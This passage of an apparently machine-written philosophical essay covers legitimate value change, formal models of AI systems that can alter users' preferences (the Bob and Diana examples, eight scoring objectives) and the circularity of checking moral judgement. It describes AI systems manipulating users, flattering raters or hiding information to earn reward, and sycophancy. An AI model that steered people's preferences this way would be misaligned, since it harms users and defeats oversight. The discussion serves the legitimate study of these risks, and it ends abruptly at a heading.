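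Waiting for regret avoids that problem but has others. Beth feels none, and the most thorough corruption would be the least likely to produce any. Regret can also come from new pressure. Critics said this of former Unification Church members whom deprogrammers had argued out of the group. Regret alone was not enough for Sharma and colleagues, whose raters also had to judge what caused it. They did not count regret over an action that merely turned out badly, or regret about values that had nothing to do with the AI.

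### Could she stop or turn back?

Ammann proposes that the legitimacy of a value change depends on how far a person determines the process herself and how far she can slow, stop or redirect it. She illustrates this with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion on jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

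Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate and Elsa's largely illegitimate. Finley's is mixed. The company designed the system mainly to make money, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing, which makes it harder to step back. But this is much milder than what the cult did to Elsa.

One reader objected that some good changes can't be interrupted. A rope bridge, for example, may be safe to cross only if people don't stop halfway. Parenthood is a better example, since it changes people's values and can't simply be undone. Ammann agreed that people can benefit from committing themselves for a time, but was wary of the reader's proposal to justify such changes by what an ideally informed version of the person would accept. There might be several such versions, and nobody knows what they would say.

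She also admits that her test would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone oppose war, unless everyone had some legitimate way of agreeing to it. She accepts this drawback because she thinks giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

Some philosophers say that a woman who freely joins a strict religious order loses her autonomy once others command her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the objection that this view reserves autonomy for people whose way of life the theorist already approves of. Ammann's test is more flexible, because under it a nun who may leave keeps much of her control. But being allowed to leave is not always enough. The teacher could have closed the chatbot at any moment, but she had no reason to, because she never saw the flaw in its argument.

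### Four cases

The fourth case is a colleague of the teacher who has long believed that all obligations come from consent. A chatbot asks him about the passer-by and the drowning child. He sees that his principle would excuse the passer-by, spends several weeks looking for a way to avoid that conclusion, finds none and gives up the principle. The table shows how he and Ammann's three jazz lovers do on each test.

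| Test | Daniel, who taught himself | Elsa, in the cult | Finley, with the recommender system | The colleague, persuaded by a sound argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the value now (Frankfurt) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Accepts how it arose (Christman) | Pass | Fail, if she can reflect freely | Depends on what Finley thinks of the company's methods | Pass |
| No bypassing (Mele) | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Pass |
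| Earlier self approves | Approves of trying | Fail | No earlier opinion | Rejects the conclusion, but may approve of following good arguments |
| No later regret | Probably pass | Pass while she stays, perhaps not after she leaves | Unknown | Probably pass |
| Could steer or stop it (Ammann) | Pass | Fail | Partly | Pass |

Frankfurt's test can't separate Elsa from Daniel, and a strict reading of the earlier-self test groups the colleague with Elsa. Christman, Mele and Ammann offer tests that give the expected verdicts on all three people, but they agree partly because these cases are easy. None of their tests gives a clear answer on Finley's case, which is the most common of the four in real life.

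A more serious problem is that hardly any entry in the last column would change if it described the teacher instead of her colleague. She endorses her new view, accepts how she came to it, used her own reasoning, could have stopped and has no regrets. They differ in that his argument was good and hers was bad, but none of these tests assesses the argument. Formal models of changing preferences have a similar limit, because the structure of a change alone doesn't determine whether it is legitimate.

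One repair is to ask whether the new value would survive the best objections, judged by the person's other beliefs. The teacher's new principle fails because it conflicts with her own belief about the drowning child, and we can see this without settling what grown children owe their parents. This repair brings back the standard of good reflection, and it works only where a person's beliefs conflict. If she heard the objection and decided that the passer-by owes the child nothing, the test would give no further grounds for rejecting her principle.

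### Do parents and schools fail the tests?

Children don't choose their upbringing, can't leave it and usually can't assess it. If these facts make a change of values illegitimate, nearly everyone's values are illegitimate. Cyr uses this point to defend Frankfurt. If acting freely today required having had control over one's character earlier, exercising that control freely would have required still earlier control, and so on back past birth. Since people do begin to act freely at some point, they must be able to act freely from a character they did not choose. Cyr concludes that Beth can act freely too, although to a lesser degree than someone who shaped herself.

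He takes his title from a short story by Greg Egan. Brain damage has left its hero, Mark, unable to feel pleasure, so a doctor gives him an artificial network based on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first he likes everything. He then learns to set his own tastes, and uses this ability to fall in love with a woman he meets in a bookshop. Mark worries that the dead men chose her, but comes to think that everyone has to make a life out of what ancestors and chance have left them.

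The argument works against anyone who demands complete control over the sources of their values. But manipulated people may seem unfree for another reason. According to Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, some philosophers think they seem unfree because they lack ultimate control, which nobody has. Others think it is because manipulation damages their mental capacities, whereas a good upbringing strengthens them.

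Beth also lost values she had spent years building, which a small child doesn't have. The four-part condition on bypassing excludes early childhood because it applies only to people who were responsible for their old values, so it doesn't cover a child whose first values come from a fanatic. For children, the ability to revise their values seems more important than consent. A daughter raised in a religion can accept or reject it at twenty if her parents also taught her to read widely, argue and make friends outside it, but not if they taught her that doubt is a sin and that outsiders lie.

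On this view, education can corrupt values, and its being common doesn't excuse it. The view also fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's requirement that any account of basic autonomy should count most adults as autonomous unless they suffer from a serious disorder or live under oppression. Under a useful test, some childhoods would count as corrupting and others would not. Ammann has not settled where the line falls and still wants to examine parenting and education.

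### Who can apply each test?

Outsiders can check parts of the process without knowing what anyone ought to value. They can find out whether a cult drugged its members, whether someone hid who paid for a message, and whether users can leave a service without losing their friends or records. They can therefore apply much of the bypassing test and much of Ammann's test. They could also compare what a person wrote five years ago with what she says today, but that would show only that she changed.

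A person can report whether she endorses a value, accepts how she came by it or regrets it, while an observer can only infer this from what she says and does. Her report can be wrong, especially if the process that changed her values also changed her opinion of that process. But an outsider who overrules her report by appealing to what she would think in ideal conditions has to choose those conditions. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual choice of full information, calm and plenty of time itself reflects a preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives.

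Testing a value against objections takes both an outsider and the person who holds the value. An outsider can tell the teacher about the drowning child, as the chatbot told her colleague, but only she can say whether she still believes that the passer-by must help.

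## Which of a person's changing preferences should an AI serve?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant has to choose which instruction to obey, even though philosophers haven't agreed on which changes of mind are legitimate. It may also have helped change her mind. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it could have learned that soothing her worries about her health pleases her more than encouraging her to eat well.

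*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses Alice's case to introduce a mathematical model of AI systems that can change what their users want. Most training methods assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. The model allows them to change, which raises the question of whether the system should satisfy the person's past, present or future preferences.

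### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers usually describe a system that acts step by step as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the system takes an action, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process*, which has five parts:

- *S* is the set of states that the outside world can be in.
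- *Θ* (theta) is the set of mental states that the person can be in. Each one, written θ, includes anything that affects her judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T* is the rule that gives the chance of each next world state and mental state, given the present ones and the AI's action.
- *R*<sub>θ</sub> is the reward function of a person in mental state θ. It scores the AI's actions as she would score them in that state.

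Because *T* covers the person's mental state, the AI can change the standard by which she judges it. Each reward function can also score steps that happen while she is in a different mental state, much as a sober man can object to what he will enjoy when drunk. The model doesn't separate lasting values from passing moods, because methods that learn preferences from people's behaviour rarely do.

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. Each exposure scores -100 by his original preferences and +100 by his changed ones, whichever he holds when he sees it. No plan is best by both sets of preferences, so someone has to decide which set to use.

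Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at the time. The first exposure then scores -100 and each later one +100, so exposing him at every step totals -100 over one step, 0 over two, +100 over three and +800 over ten. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist becomes the best plan once the system looks at least three steps ahead.

### Eight ways to keep score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

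| Objective | What counts | What the system does to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | His preferences at each step | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final | His preferences at the end | Converts him, even in a single step | Ignores what he wanted before |
| Initial | His preferences at the start | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Can freeze people, or change them in ways they come to regret |
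| Natural-shift | The preferences he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on that course, and may still change him |
| Constrained | His preferences at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Rules out welcome changes too |
| Myopic | His present preferences, one step ahead | Leaves him alone, but keeps exposing him if he has already changed | Misses long-term costs |
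| Privileged | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Depends on which set | Somebody has to choose |
| Unanimous improvement | Whether every version of him rates the plan at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing but inaction |

A system with the real-time objective can act against the wishes of every version of a person, even though it sounds fair to let each version judge the moments that she lives through. Suppose a woman would score inaction 5 and an intervention 0. The intervention would make her a more generous judge, who would score inaction 25 and the intervention 20. Both versions of her want the system to do nothing. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 5 + 5 = 10, while intervening once and then doing nothing earns 0 + 25 = 25, so the system would intervene.

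A defender of this objective could say that if the scores measure how well Bob's life is going, converting him is the right choice. This defense requires his two selves to score on a common scale, which philosophers and economists dispute. The original Bob could also protect himself by objecting more strongly the further ahead the system plans. But the converted Bob could respond by inflating his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

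Some current methods resemble these objectives, although Carroll and colleagues stress that the match depends on simplifying assumptions. A recommender system trained by reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time resembles the real-time objective, since people click on what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings resembles the final objective, because a rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed her mind. This gives the system an incentive to flatter her or hide information.

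The privileged objective would work well if designers knew which preferences were the right ones, but they can't simply infer these from a person's behaviour. As Franklin and colleagues report, Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that observing someone's behaviour isn't enough to determine both what she wants and how rationally she pursues it. A woman who keeps buying cigarettes might want to smoke, or she might want to quit but keep failing. An observer can't tell which from her purchases without some assumption about what counts as a mistake.

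### The frozen cook and the unhappy poet

A system that learns a person's preferences at the start and ignores later changes gains nothing by making that person easier to please, but it keeps serving the original preferences even after they change. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest by chance, it will try to win him back. Relearning his preferences regularly might not help, because as long as the content keeps him believing in them, he will go on asking for it.

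A version of the cooking game Overcooked shows how a system could keep someone's preferences from changing without communicating with them. The player likes delivering finished soups and has no interest in onions, but doing any task makes him enjoy it more. At one point he could easily carry an onion to the pot while crossing the kitchen, which would improve his score. A robot partner that serves his initial preferences would have a reason to block him, because he might come to like the work.

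The same objective can also push people away from the preferences it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. Left alone, he won't pursue it. An AI assistant that serves his ambition will motivate him to become a poet, and he will then hate the life, scoring it -10 at every step. The assistant will urge him to continue anyway, because his earlier self would have approved. We could replace the -10 with any lower number without changing the assistant's plan.

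In a stranger example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. The assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks the amount he originally wanted, but he is more worried and less satisfied than before.

### The cautious objectives

Natural-shift and constrained objectives both require a forecast of how a person would have developed if the system had done nothing. It is hard to say what doing nothing means for a social media feed. Researchers have compared feeds against chronological feeds, random posts and no platform at all, and each comparison could give a different answer about how much the feed changed its users. Natural development is also not always good, since a lonely man may be drifting towards a hateful movement before he opens the app.

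The unanimous-improvement objective, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows influence if every version of the person accepts it. Among the plans they all accept, it picks one where no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. Their example is Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would prefer cooking and the future teacher would prefer teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career.

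Few real choices are like Taylor's. The objective depends on every mental state that the person could reach under some plan, including states that only manipulation would produce. If Bob might become a conspiracy theorist, that possible self can veto what the system does for Bob now. This keeps the system from harming anyone by their own standards, but it also lets the least reasonable possible self block a change as easily as the wisest one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

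### Why planning less far ahead doesn't solve the problem

Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about the real-time objective. It applies where a person has two possible sets of preferences, chance plays no part, and the system can irreversibly change her preferences. If some plan earns a higher long-run average score per step after the change than any plan that leaves her preferences unchanged, then every best plan changes them, provided the system plans far enough ahead.

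This is because changing her loses a limited number of points, but the gain recurs. If a change loses 1,000 points once and then gains one extra point per step, the gains make up for the loss after 1,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he recovers when the exposure stops, but the same trade-off makes converting him worthwhile.

A shorter planning horizon prevents some influence. A system that plans five steps ahead can't find a method of persuasion that takes ten, and it has no incentive to take actions that benefit it only after twenty. But it also can't account for harm that comes later. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes readers' trust in the website, so a recommender that plans one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon could also lead a recommender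 to replace clickbait with ways of making its users addicted.

No single planning horizon is safe in every case. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influencing the person is the best plan only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, it is the best plan whenever the number of steps is odd.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a video site always recommends the video that it predicts will lead to the most viewing time over the whole session. It chooses one video at a time, but it keeps retraining its predictions on sessions shaped by its own recommendations. If the predictions are accurate and users are stable, this process eventually finds the same strategy as a system that plans the whole session. Real sites meet these conditions only roughly, and nobody has measured how much that weakens the effect.

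### Bob and the personal trainer

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at -100 and being left alone at 10. Exercise makes her energetic, and she then scores a nudge at +100, even for times when she is tired and wouldn't want one. If each step is scored by the preferences she has at that step, constant nudging has the same running total as Bob's exposures, while leaving her alone earns 10 a step. Nudging therefore becomes the better plan at the third step, as converting Bob does.

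Carroll and colleagues treat the two cases as mathematically identical, yet many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to get Diana off the couch. If those people are right about both, no objective that depends only on the states, actions and scores can give the right result in both cases. They could be wrong about Diana, though, because she may have good reason to rest, in which case the trainer is just pestering her.

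One objection is that the model leaves out facts that distinguish the cases, such as whether Diana signed up for the nudges or whether the conspiracy content deceived Bob. Most philosophical tests of legitimate change depend on such facts. Carroll and colleagues agree that the model would be better if people could also score the change from one set of preferences to another, which would let Bob object to the way the system changed him. But someone would still have to decide which facts to include and how much each should count, and Bob's two selves might disagree about that as well.

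Another suggestion is to use a single reward function that takes the person's current mental state as an input. This only hides the choice of which preferences to serve. If the function uses her current preferences at each step, it is the same as the real-time objective. Otherwise, the designer still has to specify which preferences it uses.

### Helping without a complete theory

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants might make acceptable compromises between a person's changing preferences. Parents, teachers and friends already help people whose preferences are changing, and they usually do so in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve. Societies also hold elections even though no method of combining votes meets every reasonable demand.

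The comparison with friends is limited because a friend influences only a few people, can't test a thousand ways of doing it, and usually gains little by making them easier to please. Carroll and colleagues also assume that developers care only about their users' welfare, and they expect commercial pressure to make the problem worse. But their examples use invented scores, so they show that each objective can fail, not how often it would fail with real people. In the model, Bob also stays converted for as long as he is exposed. If people resist or lose interest, as they often do, influencing them will bring smaller gains than the examples suggest.

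*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. People build their preferences out of values and reasons, and the preferences shift with circumstances. An assistant can learn to score options by a person's preferences for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where a shopper can say how much quality she would give up for a lower price. But that method doesn't settle what the assistant should do when she changes over the years.

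Adjusting the score to each context doesn't remove the danger. An assistant that earns points for carrying out its current instructions, and tries to maximise its total over time, has a reason to steer its user towards instructions that are easy to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing systems that rank two outcomes only if both occur under the same sequence of instructions. Such a system would do each task well but have no steady reason to influence which task comes next. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

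Their main proposal is to align each AI system with standards for its social role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. For an assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, including how it should act when a person's preferences conflict over time. This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. People expect a trainer to push them when they are tired, within limits they can discuss beforehand, but they don't expect a news service to remake their view of the world.

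Roles give some of the moral guidance that the scores can't, and people already use them to judge doctors and teachers. But a general-purpose assistant may act as both a trainer and a confidant, and our expectations of a confidant are much vaguer. The agreement could also suffer from the problem it is meant to solve, because AI systems may have already changed what people expect of a good assistant. The negotiators may then approve influence that an earlier generation would have refused.

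## Can people check their own moral judgement without relying on it?

People who negotiate standards for AI assistants have to use their own moral judgement, and so does anyone checking whether that judgement has gone wrong. If the teacher wonders whether she thinks well about what children owe their parents, she can only think about it more. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared such tests to asking a man whether he is honest, a question to which an honest man and a liar would both say yes.

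### The gauge that confirms itself

The philosopher William Alston used eyesight to illustrate the problem in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). If you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, I could check by looking myself or by setting up a camera, but somebody would have to look at the photographs. Any record of correct sightings that I collect to prove that the senses are reliable will depend on somebody's senses.

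Alston called such an argument *epistemically circular*. Its conclusion is not one of its premises, but nobody could defend the premises without assuming the conclusion. He called a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability uses premises drawn from that source. Perception, memory and reasoning are plausible examples. Moral judgement seems to fit too, because anyone compiling a record of people's correct moral verdicts would have to use moral judgement to decide which ones were correct.

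Alston thought that circular arguments could still have some value. Suppose a belief is justified whenever it comes from a reliable source, even if the believer can't show that the source is reliable. Then, if our senses are reliable, the record of sightings is justified and so is the conclusion drawn from it. But he admitted that a crystal-ball gazer could say the same about crystal balls, so the argument doesn't help anyone decide which sources to trust. Lynch and Silva, in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, argue that he was right to be uneasy about this.

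In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel illustrated the problem with an imaginary driver called Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank in any other way. Vogel called this *bootstrapping* and used it to argue against the theory that any reliable process can give us knowledge. If the gauge happens to be reliable, every step she takes is legitimate under that theory.

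Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem is wider, affecting any theory that lets a source give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. Such a theory makes it too easy to know that the source is reliable. Requiring us to know this first would avoid the problem, but we would have to learn it from another source, whose reliability we would also have to know first. Eventually we would run out of sources or reason in a circle, so the requirement seems to leave us with no knowledge at all.

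### What a check is worth

Roxanne's test cannot show whether a gauge is sound, because a broken gauge agrees with its own readings every time, just as a working one does. The *likelihood ratio* of a test is the chance that a sound instrument passes it, divided by the chance that an unsound one does. Multiplying the earlier odds that the instrument is sound by this ratio gives the new odds. In Roxanne's test the ratio is 1, so even a million readings would leave the odds unchanged.

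Suppose a person answers yes-or-no moral questions, and a second judge agrees with her 90% of the time if her judgement is sound and 50% of the time if it is not. Each agreement multiplies the odds that her judgement is sound by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Ten independent agreements multiply the odds by 1.8^10, or about 357, which would raise the chance that her judgement is sound from 50% to 99.7%, or from 1% to about 78%. A disagreement shifts the odds more than an agreement does, because it multiplies them by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Eight agreements and two disagreements multiply the odds by only about 4.4.

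The gain shrinks quickly if the second judge sometimes just copies her answer.

| Share of answers copied | Ratio for one agreement | Ratio for ten agreements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.80 | 357 |
| 25% | 1.48 | 50 |
| 50% | 1.27 | 11 |
| 90% | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| All | 1.00 | 1 |

If one judge is 1.8 times as likely to agree with a moral judgement when it is right as when it is wrong, ten such judges who decide independently are about 357 times as likely to all agree when it is right. If the ten all copy one another, the figure is still 1.8, because together they are worth no more than one of them. A judge who never copies can also be useless as a check. If he was brought up with the same prejudice as the person he is checking, he may agree with her 90% of the time whether she is right or wrong, and then his agreement is no evidence that she is right.

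This arithmetic doesn't remove the circularity, because somebody has to use moral judgement to supply the 90% and the 50%. But it shows that a faculty can sometimes test itself, provided that an unreliable one could fail the test. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that if our eyesight made random errors, we would notice because many of our beliefs would contradict each other, but we might not notice if it were wrong in the same way every time. Judging a case in two orders is a self-test of this kind. It can expose a verdict that depends on the order, but not a prejudice that affects both verdicts equally.

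### Trusting oneself anyway

One response is that trusting yourself can't be irrational, because there is no alternative. The philosopher Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others*, argues that nobody can establish their own reliability without assuming it. Descartes tried to do so by proving that a good God would not deceive him, but he had to trust his reasoning to follow the proof. Foley considers a person rational if her opinions survive her own most severe criticism.

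This makes rationality achievable, but First Things' *Irrationality and Intellectual Flaws* quotes Foley's admission that someone can be rational in this sense and still be massively unreliable. Beth, who woke up with a killer's values, might find that they survive her own criticism too. So self-trust may keep an overseer from being irrational without giving anyone else a reason to rely on her.

Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014) defends self-trust in a similar way. We want our beliefs to fit the world and to fit one another. She argues that because we can't test our faculties without using them, we can only judge whether our beliefs fit the world by checking whether they fit one another, so a reflective person has to trust her faculties. For Zagzebski, being rational is doing better what we already do naturally. Matthew Benton asked why losing trust would not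 also be doing better, since the reflective person has just found out that she lacks something she rationally wants. Zagzebski replied that trust lets such a person go on managing her mental life, now knowing that she wants the impossible. That is a good practical reason for self-trust, but a sceptic could accept it and still doubt that the person's beliefs are true.

### Making one's beliefs fit together

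If agreement among our beliefs is the only test we have, we could at least apply it thoroughly. Joe Carlsmith, a writer on AI alignment who works at Anthropic, describes how philosophers do this. They propose a principle, compare it with their intuitions about cases, and revise whichever seems weaker until the two fit, a state called *reflective equilibrium*. For example, a person who believes both that eating meat is fine and that causing needless suffering is wrong might give up meat.

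The method finds contradictions, so it can miss an error that fits everything else a person believes. According to The Humanist's *Does Evolution Undercut Moral Knowledge?*, if our starting judgements favour our own group, making them coherent may only refine the distortion. A defender of slavery who noticed that his talk of natural rights conflicted with owning people could restore coherence either by freeing his slaves or by deciding, as some did, that Africans had no such rights. Coherence alone gives him no reason to choose the first.

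### Looking for independent evidence

Scientists who doubt an instrument compare it with others that work differently. The philosopher Katia Vavova points out in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that we can do this with our senses, by testing our eyes against our ears. We can't test all our senses at once, because we would have nothing left to test them with.

Possible independent sources of evidence about moral questions include gut feelings, explicit arguments, the testimony of the people affected, and traditions that developed far apart. If a Swedish philosopher, a medieval monk and a person subjected to a practice all condemn it, their agreement seems to be stronger evidence than agreement among three Swedish philosophers. But we can only guess how independent these sources are, not measure it. Evolution shaped all of them, and people in power have often influenced what everyone else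 could say.

### Giving weight to people who disagree

*Conciliation* means moving your opinion towards the opinions of people who seem as well placed to judge as you are. Zagzebski argues that if you trust your faculties just because you have them and use them carefully, you should extend similar trust to other people, who have much the same faculties. She concludes that another person's belief always gives you some reason to share it, although other reasons can easily outweigh it.

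But conciliation can pull someone away from the truth if most people share an error. Suppose an early abolitionist lives among nine defenders of slavery. If she treats all ten people, herself included, as independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, her view has a net eight votes against it. Starting from even odds, she should be only about 4% confident that slavery is wrong. If she realises that the nine share one prejudice and counts them as a single judge, her confidence rises to 50%. That is still far too low, but to raise it she would have to decide that she judges better than they do, which is the question she was trying to settle.

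A similar problem arises if a person checks her judgement against that of wise people instead of counting how many people agree with her. John Cottingham objected to Zagzebski that the accidents of history that shaped our own moral outlook may have shaped our chosen authorities too. Zagzebski answered that people in many different periods have recognised the wisdom of Socrates, Jesus and the Buddha. This is some evidence that their judgements were independent, though each generation also learned from the previous one whom to admire. Zagzebski offers no formula for resolving disagreements, and thinks each person has to decide which beliefs to keep.

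### Should gut feeling check reflection, or the reverse?

Gut feeling and reflection are the two checks that a person always has. One commenter on Dai's 2018 proposals thought that people should use gut feeling to restrain reflection, since a grand theory can require mass killing that people feel is wrong. Dai replied that such feelings can't be trusted on a question as new as whether to shut down the evolving game.

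Another participant tried to answer that question with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. On this view, deleting the last copy of a digital mind is wrong mainly because it deprives the rest of society of irreplaceable knowledge and experience. Shutting down the game would therefore be fine if it were saved first and somebody might resume it.

Dai objected with a thought experiment about a universe that contains only two computers, each with one creature in it. The first creature can blow up the second computer in return for a small reward. It has no access to anything the second creature knows, so under the principle it loses nothing and may press the button. In another version, the first creature can read the second one's mind, and the second is in terrible pain that shows no sign of ending. Under the principle, the first creature should now keep the second alive for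 the sake of its unique experiences. Dai thought both verdicts left out what the creatures themselves feel. The other participant replied that the principle was meant to make sense in a range of real situations, not every imaginable one.

Dai had warned against trusting feelings about strange cases, but he rejected a theory because of how it handled two very strange ones. He can defend this because the feeling he relied on, that suffering matters, is one of the most familiar, and he said he was unsure of his answers. But the exchange shows how hard it is to test a moral theory without intuitions about cases. The commenter who trusts gut feelings has a similar difficulty. Many theories in history justified massacres, but someone can count this as a failure of those theories only if they already judge that the massacres were wrong.

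The arithmetic only partly supports Dai's view that feeling and reasoning can check each other. People often reason their way to whatever they already feel, as the Swedes did when they defended answers they had never given. Agreement between the two then proves little, because the reasoning merely copies the feeling. A conflict is more informative, because it shows that the reasoning was not a copy and that at least one of the two is wrong, though not which. Such a conflict is often a good reason to wait before doing something that can't be undone, such as deleting the creatures without saving them.

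### Can someone doubt all moral judgement?

Foley thinks a sceptic can use reasoning to argue that all reasoning is unreliable without refuting herself. The sceptic can assume for the sake of argument that our faculties work, and then show that they produce evidence against themselves when we use them carefully. If they do, this is a problem for everyone who relies on those faculties, not just for the sceptic.

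People who doubt only their moral judgement can still rely on science and logic, but Vavova disputes that this makes their doubt safer. Vavova's later paper *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* presents a dilemma for those who think evolution has misled us about morality. To claim this, they must assume that morality and reproductive success differ, for example that nobody has a duty to have as many children as possible. This is a moral assumption, and if we may make such assumptions, we can use them to correct the rest of our moral beliefs. If we may not, we have no evidence that evolution misled us.

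The dilemma is persuasive against doubts based on where our values came from, but weaker against doubts based on contradictions. If a person approves of flipping the switch when she reads that case first but condemns it when she reads it second, we can tell that one of her verdicts is wrong without knowing which, assuming the question has a single right answer. But contradictions reveal only some errors, so they can't show that moral judgement is unreliable everywhere. Anyone who concludes from these errors that people *ought* not to have the last word over AI is also making a moral judgement.

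More limited doubts avoid most of these problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when somebody points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She has reason to recheck her work or ask a colleague, and she can do so because she still trusts most of what she knows. *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism* (2014) contrasts a sceptic, who points out that your eyes might be deceiving you, with an optometrist, who has evidence that they are. It would be silly to answer the optometrist by saying that a chair looks blue to you, but you could answer her with a different test, since she has questioned only your colour vision.

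Even a limited doubt has to change what a person believes. Suppose the teacher is more than 99% sure that she owes her mother nothing, but also thinks there is at least a 5% chance that this is one of her confident mistakes. If it is a mistake, she does owe her mother something, so she can't consistently be more than 95% sure that she doesn't. She has to lower her confidence or drop the doubt.

Miriam Schoenfield argues in *Deferring to Doubt* that nobody can justify a principle that tells people to give up a belief in cases like the doctor's without also recommending doubt about everything. If the doctor must set her own reasoning aside and look for an independent reason to trust it, it is unclear why a well-rested doctor should not have to do the same. One answer is that hospitals can compare the mistakes of tired and rested doctors. Researchers can make similar comparisons for the effects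 of order and wording, but hardly yet for cases as new as Dai's evolving game.

### When is an AI system an independent check?

An AI system that learned from human judgements can still be a useful check on one person's judgement. Alston's camera could show that somebody had mistaken a sparrow for a goldfinch, even though it could not prove that eyesight in general is reliable. The AI's usefulness as a check depends on whether its errors have the same causes as the errors it is supposed to catch.

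If the teacher's mistake is unique to her, an AI system that learned from thousands of other people is not especially likely to share it. Its agreement with her might then have a ratio near 1.8. If nearly everyone who supplied the training data makes the same mistake, a system trained to predict their verdicts will endorse it about as readily as the truth, and the ratio falls to about 1. An AI system trained on respectable opinion in 1700 would have told a slaveholder that owning slaves was acceptable. Sycophancy makes matters worse, because a sycophantic system adjusts its verdict to the view its user has just expressed. Consulting several systems adds little if their developers trained them on much the same text.

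An AI system can also help by giving an argument instead of a verdict. When the chatbot asked the teacher's colleague about the drowning child, he could assess the example himself, so he did not need to know how reliable the chatbot was. He still relied on his own judgement, but applied it to a simpler question than the one he started with. People are less protected when an argument is long, or when a system has selected its examples because they persuade people.

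Carlsmith wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", extending our concepts to new cases in ways we would endorse. His main example is manipulation, since an advanced system may have to decide what counts as manipulating us in situations we can't understand. He suspects that such questions may have no objectively right answer, in which case teaching AI to handle them would be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics. But the better this works, the more closely the system's reasoning will resemble ours, and the weaker its agreement will be as evidence that we are right. A system that reasoned very differently would be a more independent check, but people would have less reason to accept its conclusions when it disagreed with them.

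How much this matters depends on what counts as a moral error. If a person's judgement is wrong only when it differs from what she would conclude after good reflection, an AI system that reasons as she does could help by continuing that reflection for longer than she has time to. But if moral realism is true, and moral facts don't depend on what she would conclude, the same system might take her further from them.

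Researchers could measure part of the independence directly by giving people and AI systems questions that have known answers but that people often get wrong, such as probability puzzles. They could then count how often a system agrees with people who are right and how often it agrees with people who are wrong. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio for those questions. A high ratio would be encouraging, but applying it to moral questions would mean assuming that the systems and their users share no more errors there than in probability.

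## How should an AI adviser be built so that people keep thinking for themselves?

An AI adviser that catches its user's mistakes can still leave her worse at judging for herself, because she may stop practising. Philosophers have proposed several designs to prevent this, which are easiest to compare on the same question. Suppose Ruth's father is 84, has early dementia and has fallen twice this winter, but wants to stay in his own house. Ruth works full time and lives an hour away, and she asks an AI adviser whether to move him into a care home.

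### One question, four advisers

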